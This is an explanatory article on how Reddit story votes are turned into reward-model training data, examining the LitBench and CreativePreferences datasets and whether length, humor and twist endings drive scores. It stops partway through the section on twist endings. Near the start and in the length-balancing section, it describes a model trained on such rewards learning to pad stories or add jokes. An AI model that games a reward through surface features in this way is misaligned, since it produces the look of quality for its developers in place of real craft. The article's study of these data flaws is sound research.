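# What story upvotes reward: length, humor, twist endings and prompt fit

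## How prompted stories get their scores, and how scores become training data

r/WritingPrompts is a forum on Reddit, a discussion site whose members vote on each other's posts. One member posts a short premise, the writing prompt, and others reply with stories, which readers then vote up or down. The forum had 18.9 million subscribers in 2025 and had gathered more than a million stories, according to Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*.

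Researchers now use those votes to train reward models. A reward model reads a text and returns a score for its quality, and a developer can then train a second language model to write text that scores highly. Developers can often check arithmetic or code directly, but they can't check a story that way, and votes on stories are plentiful and free. If readers mostly favor long or funny stories, a reward model may learn to give higher scores for length or jokes, and the second model will then write longer stories or add more jokes.

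### One writing prompt, two stories

One writing prompt on the forum is "You are Low-Key, the Norse God of really subtle mischief." In one reply, the god hides in a closet and listens to people bump into furniture that has moved an inch at a time. Another reply opens with Freyja asking Thor how practice is going, three days before a big event. The closet story scored 1,893 and the Thor story scored 214.

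A score is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes, and each logged-in reader gets one vote per item, as *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) explains. The 1,893 is therefore a surplus. It could come from 1,893 upvotes and no downvotes, or from 2,500 upvotes and 607 downvotes. (Research papers often write "upvotes" when they mean this net figure.)

An automatic notice under each new writing prompt sets out the rules. Every direct reply must be a story of at least 100 words or a poem of at least 30. Replies don't have to fulfill every detail of the prompt, and moderators remove prompts so detailed that they effectively commission a particular story. Two replies can therefore differ in genre, plot, length and how much of the premise they keep, and still follow the rules. The notice gives readers no criteria for voting.

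### What goes into a score

A story's score depends on its visibility as well as on how much readers like it. Reddit puts the highest-scored comments at the top by default, though readers can choose another order, as *What Is Reddit?* describes. More readers therefore see a story with an early lead, and some of them add to the lead. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on cultural markets in which people judged the same works differently under different social exposure.

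Posting time also affects a story's score. A story posted within an hour of the prompt has little competition and a long time to collect votes, while one posted the next day may start below a dozen others in a thread that most readers have already left.

Then there is the popularity of the writing prompt, since people can only vote on stories in threads they open. In one run of neighboring threads, a story under a writing prompt with a score of 55 got 12. Stories under writing prompts with scores of 18, 9 and 8 got 6, 2 and 1. But a story under a writing prompt with a score of 39 also got just 1, so a popular premise guarantees nothing. (Five stories prove very little either way; they do give an idea of how small most of these numbers are next to the 1,893 above.)

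The published version of *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) adds social dynamics and the author's existing reputation to the list. The 2025 version also cites reports that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged, so "what readers like" here refers to the tastes of that group.

Nobody asks voters to compare stories. Spangher and colleagues call such judgments "found" as opposed to "elicited", and they count this as a strength because people vote for their own reasons and aren't performing for a researcher. But researchers construct the comparison between two stories afterwards, and a reader who upvoted the closet story may never have scrolled down to the Thor story.

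### Predicting a score is different from causing one

It's easy to mistake a feature that predicts a score for one that causes it. A feature predicts a score if knowing about it helps someone guess the score, and causes the score if changing that feature alone would change the score.

Spangher and colleagues assembled a set of 96,080 forum stories, half with high scores and half with low ones. Notes marking an author's later edits appear in 1,439 of the high-scoring stories and 866 of the low-scoring ones, so an edit note predicts a high score. The researchers attribute the difference to popular posts attracting more edits, which means the votes come before the note.

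In other cases a third factor drives both the feature and the score. Spangher and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which horror premises draw more first-person stories and more votes. First-person narration would then predict high scores even if no reader cared about it. Here the horror premise is a confound, meaning something other than the feature under study that varies with the feature and affects the score.

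To test cleanly whether a joke causes votes, researchers would show some readers a story with the joke and others the same story without it, under the same conditions. Vote archives contain no such trials, but researchers can instead remove confounds one at a time. Spangher and colleagues do this by comparing stories only within levels of the confound, deleting the confound from the text, or subtracting the part of a model's prediction that the confound accounts for. They acknowledge that each method slightly changes the question. For example, a model fitted after controlling for genre predicts which story readers favor given its genre, which isn't quite what the forum's voters were deciding.

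A surface feature is a property anyone can notice without judging how well the story is written, such as its word count, the presence of a joke or a line repeated from the writing prompt. Craft is how well the story controls voice, rhythm, character, structure and implication. This distinction is separate from the one between predicting upvotes and causing them. For example, an easy joke might cause upvotes and still be a surface feature.

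Jokes and twists can appear in both higher- and lower-scored stories. Fein and colleagues print two replies to a writing prompt that asked for a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In the higher-scored reply, a woman pulls back velvet curtains, sings to an echoing hall, bows to applause, and then pours out the shampoo. In the lower-scored one, God and Satan have fought for ages, Satan finally wins for good, and he smears God's blood over the walls of a white room in an asylum. Both stories clearly have a twist, so a program that looked for twists would count both. The higher-scored story seems to set up its twist better. Its curtains and echo take on a new meaning on a second reading, whereas the asylum appears as the last word of the other story, with little to prepare the reader for it. That's a judgment about craft, and another reader could dispute it.

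### LitBench: pairs of stories for the same writing prompt

Two datasets supply most of the direct evidence on what story votes reward. Fein and colleagues at Stanford built one of them, LitBench, from pairs of stories written for the same prompt, with the higher-scored story in each pair labeled as preferred. It has 43,827 pairs for training reward models and 2,480 for testing them.

The training stories date from before 2023, mostly from 2014 to 2022. They come from *WritingPrompts Preferences*, a public collection of 265,174 entries that records each writing prompt's score and the text, score and posting time of its replies. Fein and colleagues collected the test stories separately, through Reddit's data interface, and kept only those posted after January 2, 2023, so the two sets don't overlap.

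They first filtered individual stories, keeping only those with at least 10 upvotes so that a couple of stray votes couldn't decide a comparison. Stories also needed at least 50 words and at most 2,048 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). The 50-word minimum is below the forum's own 100-word minimum, so replies as short as the shampoo story got in.

Fein and colleagues then paired the stories, requiring the two scores to differ by at least 25% of the winner's score. A story with a score of 13 can't beat one with a score of 10, because the gap of 3 is only 23% of 13, but a story with a score of 14 can, so the lowest winning score in the test set is 14. The winner also had to be posted later than the loser. Finally, they balanced the set for length by removing pairs until winners were shorter than losers about as often as they were longer.

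The rule about posting order comes from an earlier dataset of Reddit questions and answers. Stevens (2023) explains in *Predicting Helpful Responses* that if a later response gets more support than an earlier one despite having had less visibility, the community probably preferred it. The rule deals neatly with the head-start problem, but it discards every pair in which the earlier story won, including those where the earlier story was simply better. It also doesn't correct for reputation, so a well-known author's late story can overtake the others because of the author's following.

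Pairing stories from the same writing prompt also controls for the popularity of the premise, since both stories share that premise and appeared in the same thread.

The 2,480 test pairs contain 3,543 different stories, rather than the 4,960 they would contain if no story were repeated, so some stories appear in several pairs. A reward model that misjudges one of these stories can get several pairs wrong at once, which makes the test effectively somewhat smaller than 2,480 pairs.

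### CreativePreferences: stories above and below a score of 10

Spangher and colleagues released their dataset, CreativePreferences, in October 2026. It covers seven fields, from mathematics to humor, and one of its 42 tasks uses r/WritingPrompts. The data for that task is the set of 96,080 stories with the edit notes. The stories respond to 70,453 writing prompts. Half of the stories (48,040) score at least 10, and the rest score lower. The task is to tell from the text which half a story belongs to.

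To build the dataset, Spangher and colleagues took direct replies of at least 200 characters from a Reddit archive, removed bot posts and duplicates, and sampled the high-scoring and low-scoring halves so that their story lengths matched. Many of the low-scoring "stories" in an early version were moderators' removal notices, so a model could have scored well by learning to recognize the notices. They found 1,957 of these, all in the low-scoring half, and deleted them.

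Every story in LitBench has at least 10 upvotes, so with CreativePreferences' cutoff of 10, even LitBench's losers would count as high-scoring. LitBench therefore measures which of two fairly popular stories did better, whereas CreativePreferences measures whether a story became popular at all. The low-scoring half of CreativePreferences must include some good stories that hardly anyone saw. The dataset has no rule about posting order, and Spangher and colleagues list exposure from posting time as a weakness of the label. They also had no record of who wrote each story, so they couldn't check for the effect of reputation.

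The popularity of the writing prompt is also a bigger worry here, because most of the stories can't be compared with another from the same thread. Only 15,391 of the writing prompts have two or more stories in the set. Among those, Spangher and colleagues calculate that knowing the writing prompt removes 48% of the uncertainty about whether a story scored high. Unless they corrected for the small size of the groups, which average about 2.6 stories, this is poor evidence of how much the premise matters. If every writing prompt had two stories and a coin flip decided each label, half of the pairs would match by luck, and the same calculation on the raw counts would return 50%.

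The risk they inferred is still real. A model tested on writing prompts from its training data could predict scores from which premises did well there, making little use of the story itself. So they kept all the stories for each prompt together, either in the training data or in the data held back for validation and testing.

### From votes to a number

A preference pair only records which story won. The usual way to get from there to a reward for each story is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If the reward model gives story A the reward a and story B the reward b, the formula sets the probability that A is preferred as

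P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. Say A gets 1.5 and B gets 0.5. Then b − a is −1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability comes to 1/1.37, or about 73%. Only the difference counts, so rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%.

In training, the reward model assigns a reward to each story in a pair separately. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual winner. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if A won and 1.31 if B did. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty across all pairs, which pushes winners' rewards up and losers' down. The margin of victory doesn't affect the penalty, so a pair with scores of 14 and 10 counts as much as one with 1,893 and 214, although the narrow result is surely more likely to be due to chance.

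For LitBench, Fein and colleagues report accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the winner gets the higher reward; their best models reach 78%. Spangher and colleagues report AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen high-scoring story above a randomly chosen low-scoring one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Accuracy on LitBench and AUC on CreativePreferences aren't directly comparable, although both measure how often two stories are put in the right order. LitBench compares two stories from the same thread, both with at least 10 upvotes. The CreativePreferences AUC mostly compares stories from different threads, whose premises may have drawn very different audiences.

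## Do shorter or longer stories score higher?

In both datasets, higher-scoring stories tended to be longer. Before Fein and colleagues balanced LitBench for length, the longer story won in 65.25% of pairs. Spangher and colleagues found that high-scoring stories in CreativePreferences were on average 1.30 times as long as low-scoring ones before balancing. Neither figure shows that readers prefer longer stories, because the timing of the stories, the premises they answered and the way researchers selected them could account for some or all of the difference.

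### The case for brevity

It would have been reasonable to expect shorter stories to score higher, because they take less time to read. At 250 words a minute, a 150-word reply takes 36 seconds and a 1,500-word reply takes six minutes. Many people who start the longer one will stop halfway, and they probably won't vote for it.

Short stories are also quick to write, so a writer can post 150 words while the thread is new. A 1,500-word story may take a couple of hours, and by then other stories have collected votes and moved to the top of the page.

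Short stories may score higher because readers finish them or because they are posted earlier. Comparing them with long stories posted at the same time can separate these explanations. If short stories do well because readers finish them, they should still score higher. If they do well only because they are posted earlier, their advantage should disappear, which would mean that readers don't prefer short stories and are voting on what they happen to see.

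Posting time seems to matter a great deal. Spangher and colleagues predicted which CreativePreferences stories scored at least 10 using only the date and hour of posting and the story's place in the order of replies. They got an AUC of 0.829, compared with 0.792 for a language model trained on the text of the stories. They don't report how timing relates to length, but if long stories tend to be posted at different times from short ones, length will be linked to score even if readers don't care about it.

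### LitBench and the later winner

LitBench is a poor test of whether shorter stories score higher, because it only includes pairs in which the later story won. Suppose a writer posts a 150-word story within ten minutes of the prompt, and it stays ahead of a 1,200-word story posted three hours later. LitBench excludes this pair, but could include it if the longer story overtook the shorter one. The rule therefore removes short stories that were posted early and won, which are the winners we would expect to see if brevity helps.

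The rule can also produce a majority of longer winners when readers don't care about length at all. Take 1,000 pairs, and suppose the later story is the longer one in 600 of them, which is plausible because long stories take more time to write. Suppose also that votes ignore length, and that the later story wins 30% of the time. Later stories then win 180 of the 600 pairs in which they are longer and 120 of the 400 in which they are shorter. The rule discards the other 700 pairs. Of the 300 that remain, 180 have a longer winner, which is 60%. (The 30% is arbitrary. Any other win rate would also give 60%, as long as it was the same for long and short stories.)

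So the 65.25% should be compared with the share of all pairs in which the later story was longer, which may not be 50%. Fein and colleagues don't report this share, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Among the pairs they kept, longer winners outnumbered shorter ones by 65.25 to 34.75, or 1.88 to 1. If the later story was longer in 60% of all pairs, the ratio among all pairs was already 1.5 to 1. Dividing 1.88 by 1.5 gives 1.25, so a later story would have been 1.25 times as likely to win if it was the longer of the pair than if it was the shorter. The table gives the same calculation for other shares.

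| Share of all pairs in which the later story is longer | Chance that a longer latecomer wins, relative to a shorter latecomer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.88 times as high |
| 60% | 1.25 times as high |
| 65.25% | The same |
| 70% | 0.80 times as high |

In the last row, the same 65.25% would be evidence that votes favor shorter stories. Some of the excess of longer winners probably comes from the timing rule, but we can't tell how much without the missing share.

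The percentage also counts pairs rather than stories, so one popular story can have a lot of influence. If someone posts a long story last in a thread and it beats eight shorter ones, it can supply eight pairs with a longer winner. Like the test set, the training set reuses many stories, with 50,309 different stories filling 87,654 places. The percentage also ignores how much longer the winner is, so a five-word difference counts as much as a thousand-word difference.

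### Why high-scoring stories might be 1.30 times as long

The CreativePreferences ratio doesn't depend on a rule about posting order. Its main weakness is that it compares stories across writing prompts. If a prompt about a fallen empire attracts a huge audience and replies of about 900 words, while a one-line gag prompt attracts few readers and replies of about 300 words, most of the empire stories will reach a score of 10 and most of the gag stories won't. The high-scoring stories will then be longer on average, even if length makes no difference within either thread.

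If popular premises instead attract lots of quick, short replies, the ratio of 1.30 understates the advantage of long stories within a thread.

The ratio also compares averages, and a few very long stories can raise an average substantially. Suppose each group has ten stories. All ten low-scoring stories have 500 words. Nine of the high-scoring stories also have 500 words, and the tenth has 2,000. The averages are 500 and 650 words, a ratio of 1.30, even though nine of the ten high-scoring stories are the same length as the low-scoring ones.

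Spangher and colleagues report the 1.30 ratio before they describe deleting the moderators' removal notices, so the notices were apparently still in the low-scoring group when they measured the ratio. Short notices would have lowered that group's average length.

The 1,957 removal notices that were deleted would be 3.9% of a low-scoring group of about 50,000 texts. Even if the notices had no words, deleting them would lower the ratio only from 1.30 to about 1.25. But the count of 1,957 comes from a rebuilt version of the dataset. An earlier version had about 87,000 texts, and 42.6% of them were near-duplicates. Removal notices are nearly identical to one another, so many of those near-duplicates may have been notices. If the 1.30 comes from the earlier version, the notices could have inflated it much more.

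### An earlier study of stories on Quora

Researchers used votes to judge stories before either of these datasets existed. Wang, Chen and Li (2017), in *Predicting the Quality of Short Narratives from Social Media*, collected 54,484 answers from Quora, a question-and-answer site where some questions invite personal stories, such as "what does it feel like to be poor". They trained a classifier to pick out the answers that told a story, then dropped those with fewer than 50 words or 50 views, which left 28,320 stories under 742 questions.

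The stories were short, with a median of 288 words and a mean of 369. Their upvotes were extremely uneven. The median story had 11 and the mean was 453.8, which is more than the 379 upvotes that marked the top tenth of stories. An average like that mostly reflects a few hits, so Wang and colleagues predicted the logarithm of the upvotes instead. (These were upvotes alone, since Quora doesn't display downvotes.)

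Wang and colleagues gave their models 26 inputs in addition to the text, including word count, the numbers of views, images and grammatical mistakes, and counts of words from categories such as physical objects. They don't report how much word count contributed by itself or whether longer stories got more upvotes, so their study has no length effect to compare with the forum's.

In one of Wang and colleagues' models, adding the text of the question reduced prediction error nearly three times as much as adding the text of the story. The error was 0.5758 with only the 26 inputs, 0.5420 after adding the story, and 0.4438 after also adding the question. They suggest that questions are easier to learn from because their language is simpler and more uniform.

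Another possibility is that the model learned which questions attract upvotes. Spangher and colleagues avoided this risk by keeping each prompt's stories together, but Wang and colleagues don't mention doing so. With about 38 stories per question, most questions probably appeared in both the training and test sets. If either explanation is right, comparing stories that answer different questions or writing prompts is a risky way to measure the effect of length. Wang and colleagues also warn that Quora's ranking of answers may affect the votes, which is the same visibility problem as on Reddit.

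### Comparing replies to the same writing prompt

A more useful analysis would compare score with word count among replies to the same writing prompt, without excluding the earlier winners. No such analysis seems to have been published, though the public collection behind LitBench's training set contains the data for one.

One way to test this would be to divide each story's word count by the average for its thread, and to subtract the thread's average score from the story's score. This would compare each story only with others that answered the same prompt. Using the logarithms of the scores instead would keep the most popular stories from dominating the results. Grouping stories by how soon after the prompt they were posted would remove much of the timing problem.

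*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) makes both of these adjustments in a study of stories that people and AI systems wrote together. The researchers subtracted each prompt's average score before comparing ways of working, and they measured relative length by dividing a story's word count by the average for its prompt and round of writing. Longer stories tended to score higher for creativity, but the correlation was weak, at 0.178 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This isn't the missing forum result, because the scores were creativity ratings rather than votes and the correlation pooled stories from all the prompts.

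Small threads would make the forum analysis noisy. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) reports that an older collection of about 300,000 forum stories has an average of 2.8 per writing prompt. A thread with one story allows no comparison, and an average over two or three stories is unreliable. But combining tens of thousands of threads should reveal even a fairly small effect of length.

### Scores might rise with length and then fall

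Perhaps scores rise with length up to a point and then fall. A 100-word story may be too slight to earn many votes, and a 3,000-word story may lose its readers. A 1,000-word story has room for a plot and can still be read in a few minutes.

A single percentage can hide such a curve. Suppose five stories in a thread have these lengths and scores:

| Words | Score |
|---|---|
| 200 | 20 |
| 600 | 50 |
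| 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,400 | 70 |
| 3,000 | 30 |

These five stories make ten pairs, and the longer story scores higher in six of them (60%). Without the longest story, which has 3,000 words, there are six pairs, and the longer story scores higher in five (83%). Removing that one story raises the share even though readers' tastes are the same in both cases.

LitBench's limit of 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words, would make it harder to tell whether readers lose patience with long stories. Few stories are that long (the average in the older collection is 675 tokens), but if readers do lose patience, it should be easiest to see in the longest ones. The 50-word minimum removes the shortest stories.

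The minimum of 10 upvotes could also hide a fall in scores for long stories. If most readers abandon long stories, many will never reach 10 upvotes, and the dataset will include only the exceptions that held people's attention. Very short stories that readers found too slight could be missing for the same reason. If scores peak at some length, adding or removing 200 words near that peak would hardly change them. Many pairs would then fall short of LitBench's 25% gap in scores, so the dataset would have little information about where the best length lies.

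CreativePreferences has a minimum of 200 characters and no stated maximum, so it could include the very long stories that LitBench lacks. But a ratio of two averages can't show how scores change across the range of lengths. The share of high-scoring stories at each length, before balancing, would show this roughly, though it would mix stories from different premises.

### How the researchers balanced length

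If a reward model could reach 65% accuracy by choosing the longer story, training would put little pressure on it to learn anything harder. Fein and colleagues found that a model trained without length balancing strongly favored the longer story in most cases. Both research teams therefore removed examples until, overall, length no longer helped predict which story scored higher.

For LitBench, Fein and colleagues subtracted the losing story's length from the winning story's length in each pair. They sorted these differences into a histogram with 100 buckets, then removed pairs until it was symmetrical around zero. For example, if 90 winners were about 200 words longer than their losers and 50 were about 200 words shorter, removing 40 of the 90 pairs would even them out.

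Matching the sizes of the length differences is more thorough than matching only the number of longer and shorter winners. If only the numbers matched, half of the winners could be longer by 800 words and the other half shorter by 20, so a large difference would still identify the longer story as the winner. Matching also shrinks the dataset, since 65.25% of winners are longer and an even split requires removing at least 30.5% of the pairs.

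CreativePreferences labels individual stories, so Spangher and colleagues balanced the stories themselves. They divided them into seven length ranges, with boundaries at 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000 characters. Within each range, they kept equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring stories, dropping the extra stories from the larger group. This reduced the ratio of average lengths from 1.30 to 1.004. After they deleted the removal notices and balanced the set again, the ratio was 1.001.

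Some of the ranges are wide. One includes stories of both 5,100 and 9,900 characters, for example, so high-scoring stories could still be near the long end of some ranges and the short end of others. The nearly equal averages show only that any such differences in length cancel out across the whole set.

### Length can still predict the winner within a genre

Both methods balance length overall, and length can still be informative within part of the data. Here is an invented example with 200 pairs, in which the two stories always differ by 300 words:

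| Type of premise | Longer story won | Shorter story won |
|---|---|---|
| Comic | 30 | 70 |
| Horror | 70 | 30 |
| Both together | 100 | 100 |

LitBench's histogram would be symmetrical for these pairs, with 100 winners longer by 300 words and 100 shorter by 300 words. But a reward model that could identify the type of premise could pick the shorter story for comic premises and the longer one for horror. It would be correct on 140 of the 200 pairs, or 70%, without assessing the quality of the writing.

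The same thing can happen in CreativePreferences. Each length range has equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring stories, but the long high-scoring ones could be mostly horror and the long low-scoring ones mostly comedy. Researchers could balance length within each genre, but they might then find a similar pattern by year or narrator, and each further division leaves fewer stories to work with. Neither team reports whether length still predicts scores within genres, so this problem is possible but not confirmed.

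Length can also affect scores through measures meant for something else. Spangher and colleagues had a language model write small programs to check stories for particular qualities, and one of the three strongest checks for story scores was meant to measure the shape of the plot. It combines word count, the number of paragraphs and whether words ending in "-ed" or "-ing" become more frequent after the opening third, but it can't follow the plot itself. Word count makes up 40% of the result, and that part rises from 0.46 at 250 words to 0.96 at 1,000 words, then levels off. Balancing should limit how much this helps across the whole set, but within a genre where longer stories do better, the plot check could still be rewarding length.

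Balancing may remove some real quality too. Spangher and colleagues point out that a story can be both better and longer, and a longer story has more room to develop a character or prepare an ending. In their view, no statistic can settle whether length is part of what a community rewards or a side effect of how researchers gathered the stories. Researchers have to decide what they want to measure. They have good reason to leave length in if they want to forecast votes, but may prefer to take it out if they want a reward for craft, even though this will also remove some of the craft.

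## Humor and jokes

There is less evidence on humor than on length. A program can count a story's words, but someone has to judge whether the story is funny. LitBench reports plenty of jokes in winning stories but doesn't count them. Most measurements come from votes on things other than stories, such as standalone jokes and answers to questions.

### How a joke could earn votes

A joke needs only a sentence or two to make readers laugh. A slow portrait of a marriage may need 800 words to move anyone, and a reader who leaves after 200 never gets that far. Someone who laughs in the second paragraph has a reason to upvote the story even if they don't finish it.

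Most readers can also tell when they have understood a joke such as a pun, while an ambiguous ending leaves some wondering whether they missed the point. Hardly anyone would write a comment to say that a line made them smile, but an upvote takes only one click.

A funny story could therefore outscore a serious one that has a stronger effect on the people who finish it. Suppose 1,000 people open each story. In the funny one, 600 reach the first good joke and 10% of them upvote, for 60 votes. In the serious one, only 200 reach the ending and 20% of them upvote, for 40 votes.

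Jokes can lose votes too. A gag can ruin a deathbed scene, and readers who find a joke crude can downvote the story, which cancels out someone else's upvote.

### Setup and punchline

A common account of humor has three steps. The setup leads people to expect one thing, the punchline violates the expectation, and people then find a second reading in which the punchline makes sense. For example:

> My grandfather went to the same bank every Friday for thirty years. They never did work out how he was getting in.

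The first sentence suggests a loyal customer. The second doesn't fit, because nobody wonders how a customer gets into a bank. It makes sense once the reader realizes that he was robbing the bank, and the first sentence is still true.

The joke needs all of these steps. If the second sentence were "The cashiers all knew his name," it would not violate any expectation. If it were "He was a teapot," it would violate an expectation but offer no resolution. Some people laugh at that too, but for a different reason. If the joke began "My grandfather broke into the same bank," readers would see the second meaning from the start.

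Spangher and colleagues used much the same account when they had a language model rate jokes. One of their written criteria, "misdirection/reveal," is whether a joke uses fair cues to suggest one reading while concealing another, then switches to the second in a way the cues justify. In the bank joke, the fair cue is "went to," which fits both a customer and a burglar. Finding words that work in both readings takes some skill.

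### The LitBench reading of 50 pairs

Fein and colleagues annotated 50 pairs of stories from LitBench to see what the winners were like. The winners often had surprising humor or an unexpected twist, and they noticed many clever punchlines and much wordplay. In one winning story, a tyrant queen wins over her opponents with absurd politeness instead of war. Another, about a woman and her powerful captor, "Decimator," has dark humor that borders on the obscene.

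Many losing stories seemed dry or unemotional to them, and some were hard to finish because the plot was confusing or the wording was strange. One science-fiction story had a soldier with a chip, a woman named Gabby, a shape-shifting monster and other characters, and its point of view kept shifting. Some losing stories had bad grammar or were incoherent, but most didn't, so competent writing alone doesn't explain which stories won.

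The researchers don't report how many winners or losers were funny. If 30 winners and 29 losers had jokes, it would be true that winners often had humor, but the jokes would barely distinguish them from losers. The readers had also built the dataset themselves, and they don't mention hiding which story had won. Someone who knows that a story won will look for a reason, and may settle on a joke because jokes are easy to find.

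Even a full count of the 50 pairs could detect only a large effect. Only pairs with exactly one funny story can help show whether funny stories win more often. Suppose there are 30 such pairs and the funny story wins 20 of them. If humor made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in ten.

Writers may finish comic replies faster than serious ones and so tend to post them first. If so, LitBench's rule about posting order may also have removed some of the best examples of humor earning votes.

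### Votes on r/Jokes

CreativePreferences includes votes from r/Jokes, a Reddit forum for jokes. Spangher and colleagues started with about a million posts and grouped them by length, topic and format (narrative, one-liner or riddle). Within each group, they labeled the top quarter by score as high-scoring and the bottom quarter as low-scoring, and dropped the rest. They also merged reposts of the same joke. This left 383,786 jokes, averaging 147 characters.

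The language model rated jokes on one written criterion at a time. The two strongest criteria that Spangher and colleagues highlight are "virality/shareability," with an AUC of 0.613, and "misdirection/reveal," with 0.607. Both are only slightly better than guessing, which would give 0.5. The virality criterion covers surprise, excitement and other things that make people share a text, so a rating on it is partly a direct guess at popularity.

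Many weak criteria can predict well together. Combined with some simple automated checks of the text, the written criteria reached an AUC of 0.721, while the best model that Spangher and colleagues trained on the jokes and their votes reached 0.760. Guessing would score 0.5, so the criteria and checks achieved 85% of the best model's improvement over guessing (0.221 out of 0.260). This is the basis for their estimate that written criteria carry about 85% of the predictable signal in joke votes. (The same calculation for story votes gives 57%.) The result for jokes surprised them because they had expected humor to be one of the hardest things to put into words.

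The automated checks alone reached 0.634, but they added almost nothing to the written criteria, which reached 0.748 alone and 0.752 with the checks in a run on 16,000 jokes. The choice of language model mattered more. Three other models reached only 0.679 to 0.699 with the same criteria, although the first model may have had an advantage because the researchers had developed some of the criteria using its ratings.

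A model's high rating for a joke's reveal could also reflect the joke's vocabulary or length. To check for this, Spangher and colleagues scrambled the words of 300 jokes. A related criterion, whether the joke has a reveal that a reader can locate, had an AUC of 0.59 on intact jokes and 0.49 on scrambled ones. This fits the idea that the rating depends on the order of information in the joke.

Some of what makes joke votes predictable may have little to do with how well a joke works. Spangher and colleagues list 58 confounds for r/Jokes, the strongest of which involve overlap with jokes already in circulation. Correcting for all 58 lowered the AUC of a text-only model from 0.747 to 0.641, though the correction may also have removed real differences in quality, since a joke may circulate widely because it is good.

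### From jokes to stories

Nearly everyone who posts on r/Jokes is trying to be funny, so the results compare successful jokes with unsuccessful ones and can't show whether funny stories score higher than serious ones. At most, they suggest that among stories meant to be funny, those with better misdirection might score higher.

Even that is uncertain, because a reveal is most of a short joke and only a small part of a story. The stories in LitBench's test set average 550 words. The r/Jokes ratings come from the longest 13% of the collection, jokes of at least 200 characters, but 200 characters is only two or three sentences.

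People also open r/Jokes to laugh, while people browsing writing prompts may want horror or romance. The three written criteria that best predicted story scores were deliberate contrasts of image and tone, prose that reads aloud smoothly, and small tensions that keep the reader going. Comic stories and ghost stories can both meet all three.

Criteria may not transfer well even from one kind of joke to another. CreativePreferences also covers #HashtagWars, a television game in which the show's staff picked the best jokes submitted under a hashtag. The first set of criteria and checks for that game had an AUC of 0.529, close to chance. The AUC rose to 0.703 only after the researchers used examples from the game to search for more criteria.

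### Jokes in place of advice

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, compared people's preferences across seven datasets of paired responses. Most contain chatbot answers, but one contains Reddit users' answers to questions. LitBench took its rule about posting order from an earlier version of this Reddit collection. The researchers kept only Reddit pairs in which the winner had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser.

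The researchers converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its content, then subtracted one response's numbers from the other's. A small neural network learned to describe these differences using 32 features, none chosen in advance, with about four active in any one pair. A language model then described each feature in words, based on examples. The researchers estimated how much each feature changed the chance of winning, holding the difference in word count constant.

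On Reddit, an answer that gave a witty joke or one-liner instead of advice had a predicted win rate 3 percentage points higher than when the competing answer had the joke. If the two answers are otherwise evenly matched, the joking answer wins about 51.5% of the time. Informal language or slang had a larger effect of 7 points.

Movva and colleagues then used a language model to check several datasets for the same features. Responses with flippant jokes in place of advice were more likely to win on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one, but more likely to lose in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators compared an AI assistant's answers. Whether voters like jokes therefore seems to depend on the audience and the setting, and a result from one group of voters is weak evidence about another.

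The Reddit figure may also be a poor guide to fiction, because a joke in a story can add to what readers came for, while a joke that replaces advice leaves the person who asked without an answer. The benefit in stories could easily be larger than 3 points. Movva and colleagues also caution that their features may not cause the preferences they predict, though a model trained on the votes can still learn them.

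### Is humor a shortcut or a skill?

Voters could be rewarding funny stories for containing a joke, which is a surface feature, or for the craft that makes the joke work. In the story of the polite tyrant, the humor is also the plot, and removing it would leave very little. Another writer might add a pun to the last line of an otherwise serious story. Researchers would miss this difference if they only marked whether a story contains humor.

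In a small experiment, Spangher and colleagues had a language model write a rubric for rating jokes, then revise its approach several times after seeing where the ratings were wrong. The revisions moved toward "earned" surprise and "emotional truth," and away from puns and in-jokes. On the 48 jokes used for the revisions, the gap between the ratings of high-scoring and low-scoring jokes grew from 1.44 to 2.10 points on a ten-point scale. On 32 other jokes, the gap didn't improve. This is slight evidence that joke voters don't especially favor the more refined kind of humor, but a test on 32 jokes could easily miss a moderate preference.

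A fair test for stories would start with writing prompts that drew both funny and serious replies, because some premises are jokes (the one about Low-Key, god of subtle mischief, is a pun) and almost every reply to them will be comic. At least two people who couldn't see the scores would read all the replies, including the unpopular ones, and record whether each story attempts humor and, separately, whether the humor works. The comparison would also need to account for length and posting time, and include the pairs that the earlier story won.

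The number of pairs needed depends heavily on the effect size. The figures below count only pairs with exactly one funny story and give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

| How often the funny story wins | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | About 190 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 51.5% (the Reddit advice figure) | About 8,700 |

LitBench's training set could supply 8,700 pairs with exactly one funny story if a fifth of its 43,827 pairs were of this kind. The number actually needed would be higher, because many stories appear in several pairs. Labeling all the stories by hand as funny or not would take a very long time, but a language model could label most of them if its judgments matched those of human readers on a sample.

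An experiment with edited stories could test more directly whether readers reward any recognizable attempt at a joke or a well-made one. One group would see a story containing the bank joke as written above. A second would see "broke into" instead of "went to," which keeps the punchline but spoils the misdirection. A third would see the line about the cashiers, with no joke. If any recognizable attempt is enough, the first two versions should do about equally well, and both should do better than the third. If readers reward a well-made joke, the first version should do better than the second.

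## Twist endings

A twist is unexpected information, revealed late in a story, that changes how readers understand earlier scenes. Levin (2018), writing about the cognitive scientist Vera Tobin, describes parts of a story fitting together at the end, as in Agatha Christie's novels and the film *The Sixth Sense*.

A twist changes how readers understand the earlier part of a story without changing its words. The preprint *Narrative ‘twist’ shifts within-individual neural representations of dissociable story features* describes an experiment that relied on this. Participants listened twice to one recorded story with a twist in the middle, so the second time they already knew what the twist would reveal. When the twist comes at the end, there is no second half to interpret in light of it, and readers have to go back over the story in their heads.

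### One premise, four endings

Suppose a story begins like this:

> Every evening at nine, a woman brings an old man his tea. He asks her for news of his daughter, and she always has some.

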